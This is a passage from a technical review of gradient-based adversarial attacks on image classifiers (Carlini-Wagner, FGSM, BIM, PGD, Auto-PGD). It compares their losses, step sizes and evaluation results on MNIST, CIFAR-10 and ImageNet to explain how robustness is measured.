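Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST instances, with the easiest, a random and the hardest target class for each instance. The table gives the mean L2 norm of the successful perturbations for four of the losses, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
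| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

Cross-entropy, the usual choice for L-BFGS, always succeeded but needed perturbations 25% to 29% longer than the logit gap did. The probability gap succeeded on only 18% of the hardest targets. Its mean distance on those targets, 2.93, looks better because it leaves out all the difficult images. A distance or a success rate is misleading when a paper reports it without the other.

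The logit gap is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target is ahead. It became the basis of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The attack also replaces L-BFGS with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, and expresses each pixel value through a tanh function to keep it within the valid range. It can start from several random points near the image. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, its perturbations averaged 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the three kinds of target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls the loss the only difference from the L-BFGS formulation, which is true of the equations but not of the whole attack.

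Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the weight C. A single C works well only if the relative strength of the loss and the distance stays roughly constant throughout the search. Near the original image, the target label's probability is almost zero and barely changes. They measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ there, compared with 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. C therefore has to be very large for the search to start moving, and for one of the losses it averaged a million. Once the slope grows, the same C makes the loss outweigh the distance term, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target label along a needlessly long path.

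This account fits the losses built directly on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing because taking the logarithm of the probability undoes the flattening. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient of cross-entropy at each stage of the search. While the model is confident in the original class, the gradient is approximately the slope of that class's logit minus the slope of the target's logit, with no reduction in size. It fades to zero only after the model has become confident in the target, so the balance shifts in the opposite direction to the one Carlini and Wagner describe.

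The two-class example suggests a simpler reason why cross-entropy is sensitive to C. Its loss keeps falling after the label has changed, so a large C keeps pushing the image further. The best distance is 2.25 at C = 6 and 3.64 at C = 100. With the logit gap, the loss is already zero at the boundary, so the best distance is exactly 2 for any C of 2 or more. On real networks, C matters even with the logit gap. Carlini and Wagner found that values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave longer perturbations. They therefore search for C in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. The smallest workable C gave a distance within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

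Comparisons with DeepFool also suggest that L-BFGS overstates minimum distances. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that L-BFGS perturbations were between 4% and 30% longer than DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with average L2 norms of 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST and 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The two comparisons used different networks, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied to compare L-BFGS with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but a success rate calculated from L-BFGS distances could still be far too low at a small ε. The choice of loss can also determine whether L-BFGS works. On networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence against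 adversarial examples, it fails with cross-entropy but not with the logit gap.

### Comparing the losses at equal perturbation

Ozbulak and colleagues tested how quickly each loss changes a model's prediction. They attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each of four update rules. The first three rules used the cross-entropy gradient from L-BFGS, the sign of that gradient from the iterative fast gradient sign method (also called BIM), and the logit gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The fourth rule raised the target's logit.

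In one experiment, every rule multiplied its gradient by the same constant. In the other, every rule rescaled each step so that the absolute changes across all pixels added up to the same total.

| Update rule | Steps to change the label, same constant | Steps to change the label, equal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (L-BFGS) | 114 | 55 |
| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Logit gap (Carlini and Wagner) | 126 | 95 |
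| Sign of cross-entropy (BIM) | 80 | 116 |

With the same constant, the sign rule was the fastest, but only because it took larger steps. At equal perturbation it came last, while cross-entropy came first and needed the smallest total L2 perturbation. The logit gap was only slightly slower to compute, taking 5.8 seconds for 250 steps at equal perturbation, against 5.6 for the fastest rules. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore attribute the slowness of Carlini and Wagner's attack to its long search rather than its loss.

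This result is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the logit gap gave shorter perturbations, because the experiments measured different things. Ozbulak and colleagues ran only the update rules, with no search over C, and recorded when the label first changed. Carlini and Wagner recorded the shortest perturbation found by a long search that also penalised distance. Cross-entropy can reach the target label sooner even if the logit gap is better for shortening the perturbation afterwards.

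The sign rule's last place also depends on how Ozbulak and colleagues defined equal perturbation. When the absolute changes must add up to a fixed total, a small step along the gradient always lowers the loss at least as much as one along its sign, because it puts more of the change into the pixels that affect the loss most. When the limit is on the largest change to any one pixel value (the L∞ norm), the sign step lowers the loss as much as any small step can. The sign rule did produce much smaller perturbations by that norm.

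## The one-step attack FGSM

FGSM needs one gradient per image, whereas the L-BFGS attack can need hundreds. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to generate adversarial examples throughout training. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

### Deriving the step

Let J(x) be the loss on an image x with n pixel values, and let g₁ to gₙ be the slopes in its gradient. For a small perturbation η, the linear approximation of the loss is

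J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

An untargeted attacker wants the largest possible loss while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. The whole perturbation is therefore

η = ε × sign(g)

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the perturbation is +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the predicted rise is 0.026. The third pixel value moves as far as the first, although it contributes far less, because an L∞ limit leaves no reason to hold it back. Under an L2 limit the best small step follows the gradient itself and would mostly change the first value. A targeted version steps down the loss for the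 chosen wrong label instead.

The derivation of FGSM is only as accurate as its linear approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the image.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM is exact even though the gradient varies. The model computes a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. If the true class y is +1 or −1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). This loss is curved, so its slopes change in size as the image changes. They never change sign, because the loss always rises as ys falls and s is linear in the pixels. FGSM therefore lowers ys by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is the most that any perturbation within ε can lower it.

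Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.25. Because the attack is exact here, 99% is the model's true error rate at that size, not a lower bound.

### Why many tiny changes add up

If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, an FGSM perturbation moves the output by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so a barely visible change to an image can have a large effect on the output.

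For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the aligned perturbation moves the output by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If each value moves by the same amount but in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel and the output typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. In a two-class model, adding 5.9 to the score of a label with a 5% probability would raise that probability to 95%, while adding 0.015 would raise it to about 5.1%.

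The figure of 5.9 depends on the weights staying at 0.01, and models with more inputs often have smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned effect grows only with √n. But the advantage over random signs doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. When the weights are all about equally large, the advantage is a factor of √n, or 388 in this example.

Adding random noise to training images is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST images with random noise of ±ε added to every pixel. FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

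Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave too linearly to resist adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. When the researchers moved one MNIST image along its FGSM direction, a maxout network's logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

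*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". Mathematical support came later. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves its title claim by showing that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions of the input space. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that an efficient algorithm also finds adversarial examples in random networks with more layers. Both results concern random weights, so they don't settle how linear a network is after training.

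### First results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of model. The confidence column gives the average probability the model assigned to its answer on the adversarial images, where the paper reports it.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
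| Average of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MP-DBM (also models the images themselves) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The RBF network is the least linear of these models, so its lower error rate fits the linear explanation. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so it assigned almost no confidence to its mistakes. The maxout network's 89.4% error rate may understate its vulnerability, because FGSM is only approximate on a deep network and a single step may have missed adversarial examples for some of the other 10.6% of images.

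These perturbations are large by later standards for photographs. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is about 64 steps, just under the customary limit for that dataset but eight times the limit for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. The raw pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so if the preprocessing only rescaled them, ε was about 13 steps, compared with the later limit of 8. The paper's example at about one step is a single ImageNet photograph, which shows that such a small change can work but not how often.

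### The plateau on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM at much smaller perturbation sizes. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 steps. An ε of 2 steps cut top-1 accuracy by half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then barely changed until ε reached 32, after which it fell slowly to almost zero at 128.

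In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) put the top-1 error at 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32. They also give exact accuracies for two one-step attacks on undefended versions of Inception v3. For both attacks, any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
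| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Making the perturbation eight times larger, from 2 steps to 16, raised FGSM's success rate by only about 5 points, from about 47% to 52%. The rates are correct if the images the model already got wrong stayed wrong.

The other attack did worse at 16 steps than at 8, so an attacker allowed 16 steps would do better to use 8. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because with 50,000 images the 95% margin of error is only about 0.4 points.

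*Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks, avoids this problem by computing the gradient once and then searching along its sign for the shortest step that changes the label. An image counts as broken if any step up to ε works, so the success rate is at least as high as it would be with the full step alone. Two papers can therefore report different FGSM rates for the same model and ε.

### Why a longer step stops helping

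FGSM computes the slopes at the original image and uses them for the whole step. Suppose moving every pixel value by t in the FGSM direction raises the loss by 2t − 0.25t². The slope at the start is 2, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 2t.

| Step length t | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |

The approximation is good at one step, but doubling the step size from 4 to 8 eliminates the entire gain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a Taylor expansion to make the general point that the linear term grows in proportion to the length of the perturbation, while the leading error term grows with the square of that length.

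In a real network, the slope of the loss changes at different rates for different pixels. Some slopes reverse sign partway along the step, and FGSM keeps pushing those pixels in what is now the wrong direction. On the plateau, these pixels lower the loss about as much as the others raise it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that accuracy eventually falls to zero because FGSM adds so much noise at high ε that even people can no longer recognise the image.

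In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how poor the approximation is on undefended Inception v3 at a perturbation size of about 16 pixel-value steps. They compared one step towards the least likely class with a many-step attack. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged only 0.13, and the single step raised the loss to about 19% of the level the many-step attack reached.

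Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack to begin with a random move. It shifts every pixel value up or down by 8 at random, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the remaining 8 for a sign step. The error rate rose from 69.6% to 80.0%, even though half of the allowed change was random. Two gradient steps of 8 each raised it to 86.3%. They conclude that the loss is generally less smooth close to the original images, so a gradient computed a little further away gives a better direction for the attack.

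Part of the gain may come from a shorter perturbation. After the two moves, each pixel value ends up either 16 steps away or back where it started, which reduces the L2 norm by about 30% if half of the values return. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a similar random start helps in adversarial training mainly because it shortens the perturbation. But length alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 10 points. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, halving the plain step from 16 to 8 raised the error rate by only about 2 points.

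The plateau also appears in a newer type of image classifier, the vision transformer. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports FGSM results for one with 97.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 22.58% at 8 steps, 15.98% at 16, 13.24% at 32 and 12.67% at 64. Scrambling the images would leave accuracy at about 10%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes, while a strong attack should reduce it to almost zero.

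### How much FGSM can miss

Comparing FGSM with the many-step attack PGD shows how many adversarial examples FGSM misses. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) ran both attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) did the same on ImageNet in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, with perturbation sizes evidently given in units of 1/255.

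| Undefended model | ε | Accuracy after FGSM | Accuracy after 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 38.0% | 0.2% |

With a perturbation of a quarter of a step, FGSM does nearly as well as PGD, as the linear approximation would predict. With a perturbation of one step, it leaves about 30 times as many images correctly classified as PGD does. The CIFAR-10 result is the most misleading, because a tester who ran only FGSM would report 38% robust accuracy for a network that gets almost every image wrong under a better attack of the same size. FGSM's success rate at a single ε can therefore greatly understate a model's weakness, and raising ε may not reveal it.

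Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use these results to dispute the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. After they trained the CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples, its loss became much less curved and its accuracy under PGD rose to 56.9%. They show mathematically that, for a given slope, upward curvature brings adversarial examples closer to the original input. Suppose the loss starts with a slope of 1 and must rise by 1 to change the label. The label changes at a distance of 1 if the loss is linear, but at 0.5 if the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance.

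The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Logistic regression has a perfectly linear score and can still be extremely vulnerable, so linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples. Curvature can bring these examples even closer to the original input, while also making them harder to find in one step. The linear explanation explains FGSM's successes at small perturbation sizes well, but the plateau shows that undefended networks are far from linear over 16 steps.

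*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) uses the gap between one-step and many-step success rates to test linearity, since the two rates should be similar if the loss is nearly linear. The gap was small on the further-trained CIFAR-10 network, with 61.0% accuracy after FGSM and 56.9% after PGD. But high accuracy under FGSM alone can mean either that the model is robust or that its loss is too curved for a one-step attack to work well, so a tester has to run a stronger attack to find out which. Some models trained on FGSM examples even classify them more accurately than clean images.

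## The many-step attacks BIM and PGD

FGSM misses many adversarial examples because it uses one gradient for the whole move. BIM makes a short move, computes a new gradient at the point it has reached, and repeats. We call each round of an attack an iteration to avoid confusion with pixel-value steps of 1/255.

### Repeating the signed step

BIM starts from the original image x₀ and computes each new image from the last:

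xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(g(xₖ)))

Here g(xₖ) is the gradient of the loss at the current image and α is the step size. Every pixel value moves up or down by α, depending on the sign of its gradient. Clipping then brings back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255. If ε is 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 98 and 102, and one that starts at 254 must stay between 252 and 255.

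In the invented example used for FGSM, moving every pixel value by t raised the loss by 2t − 0.25t², so a single move of 8 gained nothing. With a step size of 1, BIM reaches t = 4, where the slope is zero, and stops there with a gain of 4. In a real network, BIM can also reverse the direction of a single pixel value when the slope for that pixel changes sign, while the others keep moving in the same direction.

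Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1/255 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, with ε counted in steps of 1/255.

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2 or 3, depending on rounding |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

They chose the rule by rough judgement, so that pixel values could reach the limit with a manageable amount of computation. The rule leaves little room for correction, because a pixel value whose first step is in the wrong direction needs two extra iterations to reach the opposite limit, and the rule allows these only when ε is at least 8.

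### Aiming at the least likely class

BIM lowers the model's confidence in the true class but doesn't choose a replacement. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a variant that does. It picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image, and moves down the loss for that class:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α × sign(gradient of the loss for the least likely class))

Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. The variant was also a much stronger attack. They ran both versions on an undefended Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Any wrong label lowers the accuracy, even if it isn't the target class.

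| Attack | Measure | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Accuracy | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Success rate | – | 60% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Least likely class | Accuracy | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least likely class | Success rate | – | 70% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

At an ε of 2, BIM succeeds on about 60% of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack (1 − 31.4/78.3, calculated as for FGSM).

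FGSM's success rate on the same type of network was about 47% at an ε of 2, so two or three iterations already help a good deal. But BIM's success rate also plateaus, and raising ε from 2 to 16 adds only 7 points. The least-likely-class variant used the same ε, step size and number of iterations and differed only in its loss, yet it fooled the network on 99% of the images at an ε of 16. The perturbation size therefore can't be the cause of the plateau, and BIM missed adversarial examples for about a third of the images.

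### Searching for the smallest ε

Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table gives the mean L∞ norm of the successful perturbations on a 0-to-1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| BIM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
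| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

A mean perturbation of 0.004 is about 1/255, while 0.03 is nearly 8/255. FGSM and BIM appear equally effective when any wrong label counts as a success. When the target is chosen at random from the other 999 classes, FGSM almost always fails because a single step along one gradient rarely reaches the target class's region. BIM takes many steps and can adjust its direction towards the target as it goes.

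Carlini and Wagner's attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time it succeeds. When the target was the least likely class, it needed a third of BIM's perturbation size but took about ten times as long. BIM did better on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target class for each image, where its mean perturbation was 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

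BIM's 100% here and 60% to 67% in the previous table measure different things. Kurakin and colleagues applied one fixed ε to every image. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and counted a success at any size. An image that changes label only when ε reaches 20 is a success under the second rule but a failure in a test at 16. So is an image that changes label at an ε of 1 and regains the correct label at 16, which can easily happen with FGSM. A mean of 0.004 implies only that at least half the images changed label at about 2/255 or less, which is compatible with BIM's 60% at that size.

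The counting rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If BIM had failed on a third of the images up to an ε of 16, those images alone would have raised Carlini and Wagner's mean to more than 5 steps, but the mean they measured was about one. There are probably few images on which BIM succeeds at a small ε but fails at a larger one. The two versions of BIM, or the networks they attacked, must have differed in some other way.

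### Momentum

Another test of BIM on Inception v3 points the same way. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, were trying to repair a different fault. BIM follows only the latest gradient, so its direction can swing from one iteration to the next, and it can get stuck at a poor local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at its neighbours but still too low to change the label. Their attack keeps a running total m of the gradients:

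mₖ₊₁ = μ × mₖ + g(xₖ) / ‖g(xₖ)‖₁

The attack then moves every pixel value by α according to the sign of m. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at the usual value of 1 they don't fade at all.

Suppose a pixel's rescaled slopes in three iterations are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5. BIM moves the pixel value up, down and up. The running totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so with momentum the value moves up every time.

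With an ε of 16/255 and ten iterations, BIM and the momentum attack both fooled Inception v3 on 100% of 1,000 images, while FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. On three other undefended networks, the success rates of the two many-step attacks differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Momentum therefore gave a white-box attacker no measurable advantage, but it roughly doubled the rate at which the adversarial examples transferred to other undefended networks.

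Dong and colleagues also varied ε from 1/255 to 40/255 in the white-box test. They kept the step size at 1/255, so the number of iterations grew with ε. BIM's success rate soon reached 100%, and the momentum attack's curve matched BIM's exactly. FGSM's success rate fell when the perturbation became large. They attribute this to its linear approximation failing.

BIM at 16/255 therefore has two results on the same architecture, 100% here and about 67% in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference. The choice of images doesn't explain it either, because the 2017 experiment used only images that all its networks classified correctly, which tends to lower the success rate. Since Carlini and Wagner also report higher figures, 67% is best read as a result for one implementation on one trained network, not as the limit of what BIM can do.

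### Random starts

PGD, the attack Mądry and colleagues used, uses BIM's update but starts from a random point within ε of the original image. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a term from optimisation. "Projected" means that after each step the attack returns to the nearest allowed point, which under an L∞ limit is the same as clipping.

BIM follows the same path every time it runs on an image, so a tester gains nothing by repeating it. With random starts, a tester can run the attack 20 times and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

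To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points would be, yet their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima. If so, a few runs would find almost as high a loss as thousands. However, the conjecture doesn't cover the choice of loss, which a tester can also get wrong.

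### Auto-PGD's adaptive step size

BIM and PGD normally use the same step size throughout, so they can jump back and forth over the best point. Suppose the step size is 2 and the loss is highest when a pixel value has changed by 3. The change goes to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and never reaches 3.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two further weaknesses. PGD takes no account of how many iterations it has left, so its loss usually levels off early and the remaining iterations achieve little. It also doesn't check whether the loss is still rising. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step size with both in mind:

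1. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel value from one limit to the other.
2. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size stayed the same at that checkpoint.
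4. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and searches more finely around it.

Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, a mild form of momentum. The tester only has to choose the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the version of PGD that most often did best. These averages mix datasets and perturbation sizes, so only the difference between them means much.

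### Iterations and restarts at a fixed ε

On undefended models, a many-step attack needs very few iterations. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255 with a step size of 1/255. The median image changed label after three iterations. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which used a much larger ε of 0.1, the undefended model's failures were concentrated at the first of 20 iterations.

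A weak attack is more likely to fail against a defended model. Mądry and colleagues varied the attack on their own adversarially trained models. The success rates in the last column are derived from clean accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and ε | Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 iterations, 1 start | 93.2% | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 iterations, 1 start | 91.8% | 7.1% |
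| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 iterations, 20 starts | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 iterations, 20 starts | 89.3% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 56.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 7 iterations | 50.0% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 iterations | 45.8% | 48% |

On MNIST, the strongest setting lowers robust accuracy by only 4 points compared with the weakest, but it raises the success rate by about 70%. When an attack rarely succeeds, a small change in its settings can greatly alter the success rate a paper reports.

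Additional iterations barely raise the success rate well before the count reaches 1,000. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 defended models at the usual perturbation sizes, starting from the original image, so the attack they call PGD is effectively BIM. The median successful attack needed two or three iterations. For the seven CIFAR models they tested with both limits, raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 iterations lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points.

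The reason is often a cycle like the one between 2 and 4. An attack with a fixed step size and no randomness repeats the same steps forever once it returns to an earlier image. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as this happens, which saved up to 96% of the iterations without changing the robust accuracy.

They also tried using the saved iterations for new random starts. On the same seven models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Other recent experiments agree that restarts change the rates more than the comparisons between models:

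- *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found higher success rates with three random starts, but the same model types remained the more vulnerable.
- *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 models after ten-iteration PGD under an L2 limit. The rankings with one start and with five had a correlation above 0.97.

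Doldo and colleagues go further and argue that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. Their evidence is doubtful. On one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under their own attack. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on the same model with Auto-PGD, the same loss and only 100 iterations, so something probably went wrong in Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD run. By Croce and Hein's figure, the two attacks are almost equally strong.

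### The choice of loss

The loss can matter far more than the number of iterations or restarts. Croce and Hein write the gradient of cross-entropy as

(p_y − 1) × ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ × ∇zᵢ

where p_y and z_y are the probability and logit of the true class, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and the sum runs over the other classes. When the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. A signed step ignores the size of a slope, so this does no harm until the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero. The pixel value then doesn't move at all.

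Large logits are enough to cause this. If the true class's logit exceeds the others by 110, the other probabilities are around 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. Dividing all the logits by 100 makes the gradients usable and doesn't change the predicted labels. When Croce and Hein did this with a defended CIFAR-10 model on which PGD had been almost useless, the attack became much more effective.

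Their more general remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. It subtracts the largest other logit from the true class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and negates it. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying these logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but reduces cross-entropy from 0.41 to practically zero. A targeted version replaces the largest other logit with that of a chosen class, and Auto-PGD runs it against the nine most probable wrong classes in turn.

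The table compares the two losses on three defended CIFAR-10 models. All the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD with an ε of 8/255 or 0.031, which is almost the same.

| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, targeted DLR | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 49% and 49% |
| 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 2% and 49% |
| 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 4% and 100% |

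On the first model, by Mądry and colleagues, the choice of loss hardly matters and their conjecture holds up well. On the other two, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported a nearly perfect defence. Running more iterations with the same loss is unlikely to help when the gradient is zero. Part of the gain comes from trying nine targets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of DLR beat the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models.

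Vanishing gradients might also explain why BIM plateaued in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. The variant that targets the least likely class didn't plateau, and the gradient of its cross-entropy doesn't vanish because that class's probability starts near 0. But BIM reached 100% with cross-entropy in the 2017 experiment, so the architecture alone can't be responsible.

Researchers are still proposing new losses. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that MIFPE, a loss designed to reduce rounding errors, outperformed cross-entropy, the logit gap (also called the margin loss) and DLR on various defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) singles out the logit gap as notably resistant to gradient problems. Improvements are smaller on models whose gradients already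 work. *SDM* (2026) tested its new attack, also called SDM, on defended CIFAR models at 4/255 to 24/255, and the attack's success rate was only 1.37% higher than PGD's and 0.80% higher than Auto-PGD's.

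## How success falls as the perturbation shrinks towards zero

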